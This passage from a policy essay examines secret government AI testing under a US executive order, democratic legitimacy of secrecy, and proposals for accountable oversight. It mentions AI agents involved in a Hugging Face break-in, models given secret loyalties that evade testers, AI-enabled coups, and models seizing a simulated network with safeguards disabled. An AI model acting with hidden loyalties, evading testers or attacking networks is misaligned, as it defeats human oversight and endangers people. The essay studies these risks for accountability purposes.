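| The framework's procedures | They may reveal details of the tests | What a company agrees to when it volunteers |
| The legal authority | Officials need candid legal advice | Whether the government has the power it is using |

Officials defended the secrecy mainly by talking about the tests. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the White House argued tests related to national security could contain classified information. Protect Democracy had asked mainly about the last three rows of the table, so for several months the two sides were partly arguing about different things. In October the government extended its national security claim to the framework and the partners'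 names.

Secret tests can go wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose the benchmark has 50 hacking tasks, and a model that solves 30 of them counts as covered, but eight of the tasks are broken and cannot be solved. A model that can solve 70% of working tasks would score 35 if all 50 worked. With only 42 working, it scores about 29, and officials conclude that it falls short of the threshold. If the benchmark were public, researchers would probably wonder why no model had ever solved the same eight tasks. Officials working alone might think those tasks were hard. They could reduce the risk by asking a few outsiders with security clearances to check the tasks, and nothing in the order prevents that.

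The evidence that officials showed favouritism is weaker than the evidence that nobody can check whether they did. On Protect Democracy's own page about the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) says the administration has used its regulatory power to play companies off against each other and has retaliated against AI companies. That is a reason for suspicion, but nobody has published evidence that officials made any company a trusted partner as a favour or left one out as a punishment. Officials have withheld the messages that might show how they chose.

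Large companies may gain an advantage even if every official is honest. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left open-source developers, who let anyone download their models, out of the preview. A small company that has not read the rules can't plan for a 30-day wait or tell its investors when a product might be ready. But Allen describes the framework as covering models whose developers do not release the code. If so, open-source developers would have less need to read it. *La Casa Blanca planea mantener en secreto su marco sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026), from the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, reports that the briefing did cover open-source models and included staff from the chip-maker Nvidia.

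Critics come from more than one side of politics. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden. No public evidence shows that officials have used the framework to block a release, but a company that remembers the 90-minute directive might still treat a request from the same government as an order.

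Hickok mainly objects that nobody outside the executive branch has a guaranteed role. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or a review by Congress's auditors. By contrast, a president who orders a covert action must eventually tell at least a few legislators. Protect Democracy says that Congress has not seen the rules. Some cleared members may have seen them without being free to say so, but the order doesn't give any member the right to see them.

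OpenAI, by contrast, published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face break-in on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups it had invited to investigate, published their own analysis of what the AI agents had done. Outsiders could compare the two accounts and suggest better safeguards, but they could not find out whether the government's own tests checked for the same behaviour. OpenAI was describing an attack that had already happened, whereas the NSA will want to use its tests again, so the example supports publishing procedures and past failures more strongly than it supports publishing the tests.

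### The Super Intelligence Force

While the lawsuit continued, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, which gave the head of the intelligence community a much larger role in AI policy. Clayton, a corporate lawyer and former financial regulator, had been director for only two months. The force has 120 days to deliver its report, which is due on 1 February 2027.

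The force will cover more than the executive order does. According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relies on The Wall Street Journal, the force will examine AI risks and how the government learns about hacks, breaches and other incidents, then recommend ways to respond better under existing law. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and the venture capitalist David Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice will take part from outside government. Officials said industry would keep the main responsibility for managing risks.

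Clayton has described his task largely as keeping the American lead. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Journal, arguing that the United States could deal with AI's dangers better if it was first. A Chinese official could use the same argument to justify going faster. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, another member of the task force, has called AI leaders' warnings of existential risk alarmist and unhelpful, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. These statements give some reason to doubt that the task force will take up dangers beyond hacking, though its members could change their minds when they see the evidence.

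Clayton is an intelligence chief, but he could still publish the force's report. If he bases its conclusions on the classified benchmark, though, readers won't be able to check the most important evidence.

Congress may soon press harder for that evidence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in the November elections and that the incoming leaders of several committees have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House. House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help Congress respond when AI systems malfunction. Agencies cannot use the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions to withhold records from Congress, although a president can resist a demand in other ways. From January the new committees could ask for the seven-page framework.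 If officials provide it in classified form, legislators will be able to check the rules but will not be able to tell voters what is in them.

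## Can secret action be legitimate in a democracy?

Voters can't judge the government's AI framework for themselves if they can't read it. Officials may lack legitimacy, the right to impose their rules, even if those rules are excellent.

### Kant's publicity test

In his 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*, Immanuel Kant proposed a test for the maxims, or general policies, behind political acts. A policy is unjust if announcing it would defeat it by turning everybody against it. One of his examples is a country whose neighbour is growing frighteningly strong. Kant thought the country may not join other weak countries in attacking before the neighbour has harmed anyone, because a neighbour that learned of such a policy would strike first. Critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction fear that threats to sabotage data centres would have the same effect.

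One objection to Kant is that some just policies fail if announced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a planned police raid on the mafia. If the police publish the date, the mafiosi will hide that day, but this doesn't make the raid unjust. Kant can answer that his test applies to the policy and not to every detail, and that a policy such as "the police may raid criminal gangs without warning" still works when it is public.

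That answer raises a new difficulty because Kant never says how general the policy should be. Almost any police work fails the test if the policy specifies a date and an address, while almost anything passes if the policy is "officials may do whatever protects the public". It is also unclear why a policy that defeats itself when made public should be unjust. The philosopher David Luban suggests that the failure counts against a policy only if the people who would frustrate it have good moral reasons to do so. Mafiosi who flee a raid have no such reasons, but citizens who would resist being imprisoned without trial do.

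Kant admitted that a policy can pass the publicity test and still be unjust, since a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide anything. A superpower could announce that it will wreck any foreign laboratory it dislikes, and then do so.

### A public rule for a secret act

Kant asks only whether officials could announce a policy, but Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, requires an actual debate. He argues that officials may keep a policy or an operation secret only if they have justified that secrecy in a process that is not itself secret. For the mafia raid, a legislature would openly debate whether the police may make surprise raids, who must approve them and when the results become public, while the police would keep the date secret.

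This works fairly well for surveillance. Suppose GCHQ wants to read the emails of the foreign laboratory that worries the six researchers. Anyone can look up the British law that permits interception and requires a judicial commissioner's approval. The laboratory's scientists can learn from it that Britain reads some foreign emails, but not whether it reads theirs. An agency may even refuse to say whether it holds a particular record, because a "yes" could reveal the target. American lawyers call this a Glomar response. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no reason to reject such responses if the public has debated the grounds for them and somebody checks how officials use them.

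The American programme that collected phone records in bulk, which Edward Snowden exposed, broke Thompson's rule. Congress had passed the statute in public, but a secret court interpreted the word "relevant" so broadly that it covered records of nearly every American's calls. Voters could not have learned of this interpretation by reading the statute. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorised the programme.

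Sabotage is a harder case. The United States could have adopted a public rule that covered Stuxnet, such as one allowing it to damage equipment at a nuclear plant operating in defiance of the Security Council, provided nobody was likely to get hurt. (In 2006 the Council had demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium.) Publishing that rule would not have helped Iranian engineers find the malicious program. But no such rule existed. The law on presidential findings sets out who must approve an operation but gives little guidance on what the operation may damage. American officials might have been reluctant to publish a rule that other governments could copy and apply to American plants.

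Even with a good rule, citizens would struggle to check whether officials had followed it. An agency can publish how many interception warrants it used in a year without naming anyone, but a government that denies an act of sabotage can't easily report on it. Citizens who don't know who was responsible can't hold anyone to account. Later disclosure could solve the problem, but there has been none for Stuxnet.

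*Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* approaches the question through the nature of political authority. Authority is normally content-independent, meaning people have a reason to accept a decision because of who made it and how, whether or not they like it. A citizen should pay a lawful tax even if she thinks it foolish. But she may not know what a secret order contains, or even that anyone has made a decision. A public rule at least gives her something to accept or reject, provided it is more specific than "Protect humanity" and she can name some acts it forbids.

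### Can secrecy make an act right?

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held nearly the opposite of Kant's view. As a utilitarian, he thought the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. In *The Methods of Ethics* he argued that some acts can be right only if they stay secret, because breaking a useful rule once can do good, but breaking it publicly would weaken the rule. He added that this opinion "should itself be kept comparatively secret". A government that followed his advice would fail Thompson's test, because the public would not even know that officials allowed themselves such secrets.

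Bernard Williams used the term "Government House utilitarianism" for a system in which an elite follows a sophisticated morality of its own and teaches a simpler one to the people it rules. The name refers to the residences of British colonial governors.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), published in Polish as *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013). They imagine a general who lets off a deserter with two small children. Other fathers might desert too if the whole army heard about it, but if only one or two trusted officers know, the children keep their father and the army loses nothing. They also consider a surgeon who secretly kills one patient and uses his organs to save four others. They say this would be right if secrecy were certain, but in the real world it never is, so nobody should advise a doctor to consider it,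 even in private.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer agree with Williams that the governors' sense of superiority was objectionable, but deny that secret morality requires it. Anyone who acts in secret must also accept others doing the same in similar circumstances. An American official who approves a secret attack on a Chinese laboratory on these grounds would therefore have to accept a Chinese official's secret attack on an American one, if the evidence and the danger were similar.

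De Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument with the philosopher Brad Hooker bears most directly on existential risk. Hooker thinks people should follow the rules that would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted them, and he rejects Sidgwick's secret morality as wrong even where it would do more good. But one of his rules is to prevent disasters. De Lazari-Radek and Singer point out that preventing a disaster might require an act that would cause another disaster if people heard of it, so Hooker must sometimes allow secret morality. Human extinction is the most likely case for this exception because it would be a disaster by any definition.

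Hooker's reply, *Publicity in morality* (2010), defends the requirement that moral rules be suitable for people to acknowledge openly, teach to children and use to justify themselves to others. That requirement need not forbid every secret act. A society could openly teach that officials may act in secret to prevent a catastrophe, much as it teaches that police may plan surprise raids. This would be closer to Thompson's position than to Sidgwick's.

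De Lazari-Radek and Singer themselves favor openness most of the time. Shared rules help people trust one another, and most people would rather not have officials deceive them. Open discussion also catches mistakes, and elites easily believe that what suits them is best for everybody. Colonial officials could consult each other and London but not the people they governed. Officials who plan to sabotage a laboratory have the same problem, because they can't ask its scientists what the laboratory is making.

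In an interview that Bryan Caplan's blog reprinted as *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, the podcaster Joe Walker asked Singer for a historical case in which a well-meant deception had worked. Singer couldn't think of one on the spot. He offered the invasion of Iraq as a deception that had gone badly wrong, because he thought some people around President Bush knew that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. The example is doubtful, since the official reviews mostly blamed bad intelligence. As Walker had suggested, successful deceptions might stay hidden, and the same can be true of successful covert operations.

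### What is one chance in a million worth?

A consequentialist can argue for secret action with simple arithmetic. There are about 8 billion people, so an operation that cuts the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, before counting anyone born later. If the CIA estimates that sabotaging the foreign laboratory would reduce the risk by that much and kill 20 workers, the decision looks easy.

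A government would be reckless to ignore even a small probability of extinction, but nobody can observe whether that probability has fallen from ten in a million to nine. An agency that nobody can check could as easily claim a reduction of one in 100,000 as one in a million. The larger figure would mean an expected 80,000 lives saved, and no later event would show that the agency had exaggerated.

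The table adds three complications, one at a time. The 27% is the chance that an alarm was true in the earlier example of 100 suspect sites. The other figures are invented.

| What the calculation includes | Expected lives saved | Expected deaths | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's claim | 8,000 | 20 | +7,980 |
| Error: only 27% of such laboratories are dangerous | 2,160 | 20 | +2,140 |
| Abuse: half of such claims hide a bid for national advantage and save nobody | 1,080 | 20 | +1,060 |
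| Retaliation: a one-in-a-million chance of a war that kills 2 billion | 1,080 | 2,020 | −940 |

If the war risk were ten times smaller, the balance would be positive again, at +860. The table therefore does not prove that the operation is wrong, because the answer depends on quantities nobody has measured. An official who multiplies the tiny probability of a pandemic by billions of lives should do the same with the tiny probability of a war between nuclear powers.

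Rival claims make the problem worse. Another country's intelligence agency might believe that the laboratory is developing a vaccine that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million, and that sabotage would stop the work. By its estimate, 8,000 lives are also at stake. If neither agency will show its evidence, an outsider has no reason to prefer one estimate to the other. And if five governments adopt a policy of attacking whenever their own secret estimate is positive, the world risks retaliation from all five.

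High stakes are a poor reason to avoid scrutiny, since a mistake in either direction could do so much harm. Calculating the stakes also doesn't determine who has the right to act on the result. A private company with the same evidence as the CIA would reach the same result, but few people would let it sabotage a foreign laboratory.

### Supreme emergency

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) sets a much higher bar. Walzer forbids deliberate attacks on innocent people, whatever the benefits, except in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he takes from Winston Churchill. The danger must be imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. He thinks the bombing of German cities may have met both conditions early in the Second World War, when Britain was fighting Nazi Germany almost alone and had no other way to strike at it. By mid-1942 the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war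 and the exception no longer applied, yet most of the German civilian deaths from the bombing came after that. Walzer also denies that the atomic bombing of Japan met the standard.

Human extinction is horrifying enough to meet Walzer's test, but existential dangers are seldom clearly imminent. Walzer would not permit killing innocent people over a technology that might be dangerous in 40 years, or over a one-in-a-million risk.

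Someone worried about AI or engineered pathogens might object that waiting until a danger is imminent could mean waiting until nothing will help. Perhaps the test should be whether this is the last chance to act, which seems reasonable in principle because emergency exceptions exist to prevent disasters. But a last chance is much harder to verify than an imminent danger. People can see an army massing at a border, whereas a claim that sabotage will work this month and fail next year is a forecast, and officials who already want to act will be inclined to believe it.

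Walzer thought that nuclear weapons had made supreme emergency a permanent condition, in which governments maintain deterrence by threatening, year after year, to kill millions of civilians. A danger from AI that lasts for decades could similarly turn an emergency power into ordinary policy.

Less harmful acts don't need such an extreme justification. Reading a laboratory's emails kills nobody, and neither does breaking equipment in an empty building if all goes well. Walzer's exception matters once officials expect innocent people to die. He also thinks leaders who override innocent people's rights should bear the guilt, even when they had to act. Leaders can easily avoid that guilt when an operation is secret, because hardly anyone knows what they did.

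### Fabre's rights and Sagar's doubts

Walzer begins with the rules of war, but most spying happens in peacetime. In her 2022 book *Spying Through a Glass Darkly*, the philosopher Cécile Fabre argues that espionage is justified, and sometimes a duty, when it protects people from violations of their fundamental rights. She adds that it must be necessary, likely to work and proportionate to the harm. In her view, a government may spy to protect foreigners as well as its own citizens, but not merely to help its companies win contracts.

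On this approach, officials could justify reading the laboratory's emails even with a 27% chance that it was dangerous, because so many people's right to life might be at risk. Stealing its technique for use in a weapon would be much harder to defend. Fabre's book is about gathering and protecting secrets, so it does not directly settle when sabotage is justified. Similar conditions would make sabotage harder to justify, since breaking equipment can injure people and a diplomatic protest might have been enough.

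Rahul Sagar is more concerned with how anyone could tell whether officials had met such conditions. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political theorist accepts that governments need secrets but doubts that any overseer can reliably police their secrecy. Judges usually lack the knowledge to contradict officials who say that disclosure would be dangerous. Legislators may have the knowledge, but they work in secret too, so the public can't tell whether they are diligent, partisan or too friendly with the agencies. Anyone appointed to watch the legislators would also have to work in secret, so the public couldn't judge them either.

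Sagar reluctantly ends up relying partly on leaks. Leakers and journalists also have their own interests, and nobody elected them. He thinks a responsible leaker should have clear evidence of wrongdoing, limit what she reveals and normally identify herself so the public can judge her motives.

The two books can support different judgments of the same case without contradicting each other, because an operation might respect everybody's rights, as Fabre requires, while citizens have no good grounds for believing that it does. Sagar's doubts go too far if he requires certainty, because voters trust people they can't fully check in every other part of government. Two legislators from rival parties, each with something to gain by exposing the other's mistakes, are more trustworthy than one official. But they give much weaker assurance if both parties approved the operation and would be embarrassed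 by it.

### People with no vote

About 340 million people live in the United States, so of the 8,000 expected lives in the CIA's calculation, roughly 340 are American. The other 7,660 are in other countries. People there would benefit if the agency was right and might die in a war if it was wrong, but they can't vote for or against the president who decides.

Thompson's rule, applied only within one country, gives no say to people in other countries. Congress could thoroughly debate the sabotage of foreign laboratories without hearing from anyone who works in one. John Stuart Mill saw a similar problem when British women could not vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he supported open ballots partly because he thought voters were answerable to people without a vote as well as to each other. The entry suggests resident foreigners and children as examples today. Extending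 his argument to people in other countries is a bigger step, but they too have to live with a decision and can't remove whoever made it.

The intervening government can fairly reply that a state running a reckless laboratory also endangers billions of people without asking them, so it can hardly complain when outsiders interfere without its permission. This is a good answer to the officials in charge of the laboratory, if it really is reckless, but not to a cleaner who dies in the explosion or to the population of a third country drawn into the fighting.

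A treaty could give other countries a say in the rule, as MIRI's draft agreement on superintelligence would do through the governments that joined. Some governments are unelected, though, and their consent is a weak substitute for their people's. Negotiation would also take time, which supporters of secret action fear they lack. But it would let foreign governments object to a proposed rule before anyone used it, and their objections might reveal a mistake. People have the kind of rights Fabre defends whether or not they can vote, but those rights are easier to ignore when nobody speaks for the people who hold them.

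### Secret control of advanced AI

Secret control of a powerful AI system could eventually deprive voters in the acting country of their say as well. Coup leaders have always needed other people, such as soldiers to seize buildings and clerks to keep the government running, any of whom may refuse. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing those people's jobs. A president might replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. A developer might build in a secret loyalty that testers miss. Or a few people might have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

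A classified project would increase some of these dangers, because only a small cleared group would have access and few outsiders could test the system for hidden loyalties. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that an automated army could be an especially attractive target for hackers, because a successful attack might let them control it rather than just disable it.

The same paper explains how a temporary lead could become permanent. Suppose two countries follow the same growth curve, one a year behind the other, and output doubles in the first year, triples in the second and quadruples in the third. The leader produces twice as much as the follower after one year, three times as much after two and four times as much after three. If output doubled every year, the ratio would stay at two to one. It is very uncertain whether AI will cause growth that keeps accelerating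 like this, but if it does, a government that hides its lead for two years may leave others with little chance to catch up.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) urges some caution about such arguments. Concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe, and anyone who predicts one should explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar offer such an explanation, which is that soldiers can't disobey orders if AI has replaced them. But their account of how a coup might happen is not evidence that one is likely. Dispersed power is not automatically safe either, because if many groups have a dangerous system, it may be impossible to monitor them all.

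Supporters of a secret national project can also argue that a democracy should succeed before a dictatorship does. This is a serious argument, but it holds only if courts, elections and civil servants willing to disobey orders will still restrain the leaders who control the system.

Those leaders could protect the model without hiding who controls it. A government can announce that it keeps the weights in a guarded building, and publish who may give the system orders and which orders it must refuse, without helping a thief much. But if it announced that the system secretly obeys the president alone, soldiers, judges and legislators would refuse to let the government use it. Unlike the mafiosi who hide from a police raid, they would have good moral reasons to resist, so a secret loyalty fails Kant's test even with Luban's correction.

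## What would make secret action against existential risk accountable?

A published rule about who may give orders to a secret AI system does little good if nobody outside the project can check that people follow it. Governments have tried several kinds of outside checks, mostly on surveillance, and reformers want to extend them to AI testing. All of them take time or money, and most add some risk of a leak.

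### Splitting the NSA's two jobs

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps set the threshold for covered frontier models and decides which models cross it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch a mistake. The NSA also has an interest in which models are covered, because the government can get early access to them.

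Liu would bring in outside assessors but leave the final decision to cleared federal agencies. Her precedent is FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. An outside assessor examines the service, and officials then decide whether to accept the risk. Cloud companies have long complained that approval is slow and expensive. They also usually pay their own assessors, which gives the assessors a reason to be lenient.

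To avoid that problem, Liu wants the Defense Department to use federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but thinks both are manageable because the centres already work for the department.

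The centres are less independent of the government. They must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that supports them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. The NSA sponsors one of the four that Liu names, the Center for Communications and Computing. That centre may understand the benchmark best, but it would be a poor choice to check the NSA's work.

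Private evaluators have the opposite problem, because they need the companies' permission. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that companies would not choose their own. Congress could use a similar body to choose who checks the NSA.

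Liu's other proposal concerns the trusted partners who receive powerful models early. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing them. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute worried that officials could use the choice against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Liu wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to consult the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A regional power company that officials turned down could then point to the criterion it met. Publishing the criteria would not reveal any partner's name, so this is one of the easiest reforms available. But somebody with access to the names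 would still have to check that officials applied the criteria fairly.

### Someone to argue the other side

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court normally hears only from the government. Since 2015 its judges have been able to appoint an outside adviser, called an amicus curiae, to argue for privacy or explain a technology. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts must report each year how many advisers the judges appointed, who they were, and how often a judge found an appointment inappropriate.

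The advisers have made some difference. In 2018 they argued that the FBI's rules for searching surveillance data for information about Americans were inadequate. The judge largely agreed, and after an appeal the FBI had to keep better records of its searches. But the judges appointed no adviser when the FBI applied to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, in 2016 and 2017. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications. An adviser who saw only the applications might have missed the omissions too, so anyone appointed to oppose an application needs access to the underlying files.

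Appointing an opponent for every case would be slow. The court received 352 applications in 2024, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Activities of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts for 2024*. Covert sabotage is presumably much rarer, so an opponent would be more practical there. Before the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, officials asked a separate group of analysts to challenge the CIA's case, and some of them put the chance that he was there as low as 40%. President Obama went ahead, but he knew how uncertain the evidence was. Before a president approved sabotage of the foreign laboratory, a biologist with a security clearance could similarly argue that the lab was making a vaccine.

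### Technical help for legislators

Senator Rockefeller complained that he could not consult his staff about secret surveillance. A fairly simple remedy is to give security clearances to a few technical experts who would work for the intelligence committees. In the late 1990s the Senate intelligence committee recruited a group of cleared outside experts, who warned that the NSA was falling behind changes in communications technology.

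Congress also once had its own Office of Technology Assessment. In 1988 the office warned that software for a proposed missile-defence system might fail catastrophically the first time anyone used it in battle. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, saving about $20 million a year. If Congress rebuilt it, its experts could still examine only what the agencies showed them. Presidents would also have to let the experts join Gang of Eight briefings, where legislators need them most.

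### Summaries and deadlines

Merve Hickok objects that EO 14409 requires no unclassified summary for Congress. That would be easy to fix in principle, since agencies already publish summaries of secret surveillance. But officials can choose flattering words. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) said that FBI searches for information about Americans had "increased slightly". Nextgov/FCW obtained a letter to senators showing a rise from 5,518 to 7,413, apparently for the same year (*FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*, 2026). A law that requires summaries should therefore specify the figures they must contain.

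The letter reached the senators in March 2026, while the White House was pressing Congress to extend the surveillance law without changes. Expiry dates help legislators get information because officials need their votes. An expiry date also forced the 2015 vote that ended the bulk collection of phone records. But a useful power may lapse during an unrelated dispute, or legislators may renew a bad one out of habit.

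Deadlines for declassification have a mixed record. ODNI released the surveillance court's decisions of 20 February and 18 March 2025 after 180 and 178 days. Congress had set a 180-day limit for reviewing such decisions the year before, and officials seem to have used nearly all of it. Records of covert action have taken far longer to come out. In 1989 the State Department published an official history of American policy towards Iran in the early 1950s that left out the CIA's part in the 1953 coup. After historians protested, Congress required the department's histories to be thorough and to appear within 30 years of the events. The department did not publish a full account of the coup until 2017, 64 years afterwards.

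### Partial publication in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the science department, not to an intelligence agency. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* promised "publicly accountable evaluations" but said only governments could run tests that need very sensitive security knowledge. The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, later said it would keep details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. It would publish some results but restrict commercial and security-related information.

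On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It had tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Two of them took control of the network in every completed run, and the third, an older model, always failed. The institute also reported reasons to discount the result, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). It had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a wrongly configured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. If the NSA made a similar mistake in a classified test, outsiders would not hear about it.

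The institute nevertheless has close ties to British intelligence. The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, helped review the design of the simulated network. An early progress report from the institute named GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, as a member of its advisory board. The institute's findings also inform its work with "national security partners", according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. So intelligence officials are involved in Britain's AI testing, but the tests are run and the results published by a civilian body that does not need software flaws for spying.

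The institute can also warn the public quickly. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that on 29 November 2026 the institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The government published the four-page letter the next day. But this happened because Burnham asked for it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A prime minister who disliked the message might not have asked.

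Access to new models is the weakest part of the British approach. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Britain announced in October that it could test the latest models, but its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Access depends on voluntary agreements, so the institute has some reason to avoid offending developers.

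The American civilian body that tests AI, now called CAISI, has become less open. It has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent head. The Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that, according to two former officials, its leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

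CAISSI has still taken part in one case of partial publication. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a chemistry test that Scale AI developed with it. Scale announced that the test had 600 questions and that the best of about 30 models answered roughly 67% correctly, but withheld the test data so that models could not learn the answers.

### One secret test from start to finish

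These safeguards could be combined in a test of an AI model's hacking ability. The design below is a proposal, though most of its parts have precedents. NIST sets the threshold on the NSA's advice, the NSA runs the test, and a research centre that the NSA doesn't sponsor checks the work of both. In this example, a developer submits its model on 1 March.

| When | Developer learns | Assessor learns | Legislators learn | Public learns |
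|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | The procedures and how to appeal | Every task and the threshold | The assessor's opinion of the tasks | The procedures, legal authority and criteria for partners |
| By 30 March | Its score, the decision and broad reasons | The full results and the NSA's reasons | The decision, the partners' names and any disagreement | Nothing |
| Public release | Nothing new | Nothing new | Any change to the decision | That officials tested the model |
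| 30 September | How its test compared with others | Any later evidence of mistakes | The same evidence, with the names of the models | How many models officials tested, how many were covered, and how often the assessor disagreed |
| Three years later | The retired tasks | Any reason for keeping tasks secret | The same reason | The old tasks and threshold, unless an official renews the secrecy in writing |

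Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the benchmark has 50 tasks, a model must solve 30 to be covered, and eight tasks are broken. In February the assessor asks human experts to try every task and finds the eight that nobody can solve. NIST keeps the standard at 60%, so a model now needs to solve 26 of the 42 working tasks. The model solves 29 and is covered, though it would not have been under the original threshold of 30.

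The assessor can't overrule the NSA. If the two disagree, both opinions go to the intelligence committees, whose technical staff can ask the agency to explain. This would not help much if the committees ignored the dispute, but voters would at least learn of it from the September summary.

Sabotage allows less disclosure. The public could see the rule beforehand, and an opponent with a security clearance could argue against the operation before the president approved it, with legislators able to hear both sides. The government would have to disclose the operation after, say, ten years unless the president at the time gave the committees written reasons for waiting. Even then, disclosure might provoke retaliation against people who had nothing to do with the decision.

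### Every added reader is a risk

An intelligence officer might object that these assessors and advisers are more people who could leak. Suppose 20 people know a secret and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak is about 18%, and adding ten people raises it to 26%. If careful vetting cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, adding ten people raises the chance of a leak only from about 2% to 3%. Nobody knows the real figures, and a foreign spy would try to recruit whoever was easiest to reach.

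This is a good reason to give each reader only the information they need. A legislator can judge a test's error rate without seeing the tasks, and the public can read the procedures without learning the threshold. Extra readers may also prevent some leaks, because an employee who can take a complaint to an independent assessor has less reason to call a journalist.

A leak matters more when officials can't repair the damage. If somebody leaks the hacking tasks, the NSA can write new ones, although this might take months. Officials couldn't repair a leak of the six researchers' pathogen method by replacing it, so one or two biologists with the authority to object would be better reviewers for that finding than a large committee.

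### Rules for organisations

A catastrophic-risk organisation can adopt safeguards of its own without waiting for a government to reform. Only some of them have close precedents.

| Safeguard | Existing practice or proposal? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy on contacting agencies | Proposal; MIRI announced a policy on withholding research in 2018, but it did not cover contacts with agencies | Staff may follow the policy when a case needs judgement |
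| Approval by two people | Common for charities' payments; a proposal for contacts with agencies | Delay, and more missed warnings |
| Dated record for later release | Proposal; Google's Project Zero usually publishes software flaws after a fixed period | Somebody may steal the record, or a court may demand it |
| Disclosure of government funding | Partly existing; US charities report total government grants in their public tax returns | Some partners may stop cooperating |
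| List of requests to refuse | Proposal; the Peace Corps bars people who have worked for the CIA | The organisation may lose influence or a contract |

The six researchers could put their policy on two pages. It would name the staff who may contact an agency, list the four questions they must answer first, and state how they will send dangerous details and when they will consult outsiders.

Two people would have to approve each contact, and one of them should not have worked on the finding. If each independently misjudges 20% of cases, requiring both approvals reduces the chance of making an unwise contact from 20% to 4%, but raises the chance of missing a wise one from 20% to 36%. The policy therefore needs an exception for emergencies such as the stranger's emails, so that whoever reads them can call the police first and tell a colleague afterwards.

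The record should state what the institute reported, to whom, and what it asked officials to do, but it should not repeat the method. The institute could leave a copy with its lawyer and decide after five years whether to publish it. Before a staff member accepts a security clearance, the institute should agree with officials on what it may still publish from the record.

An institute's funding disclosures should name the agency and the project, because readers can't tell from a total for government grants whether the money paid for a public-health study or work for the CIA. If an agency insists on hiding its name, the institute can turn the money down.

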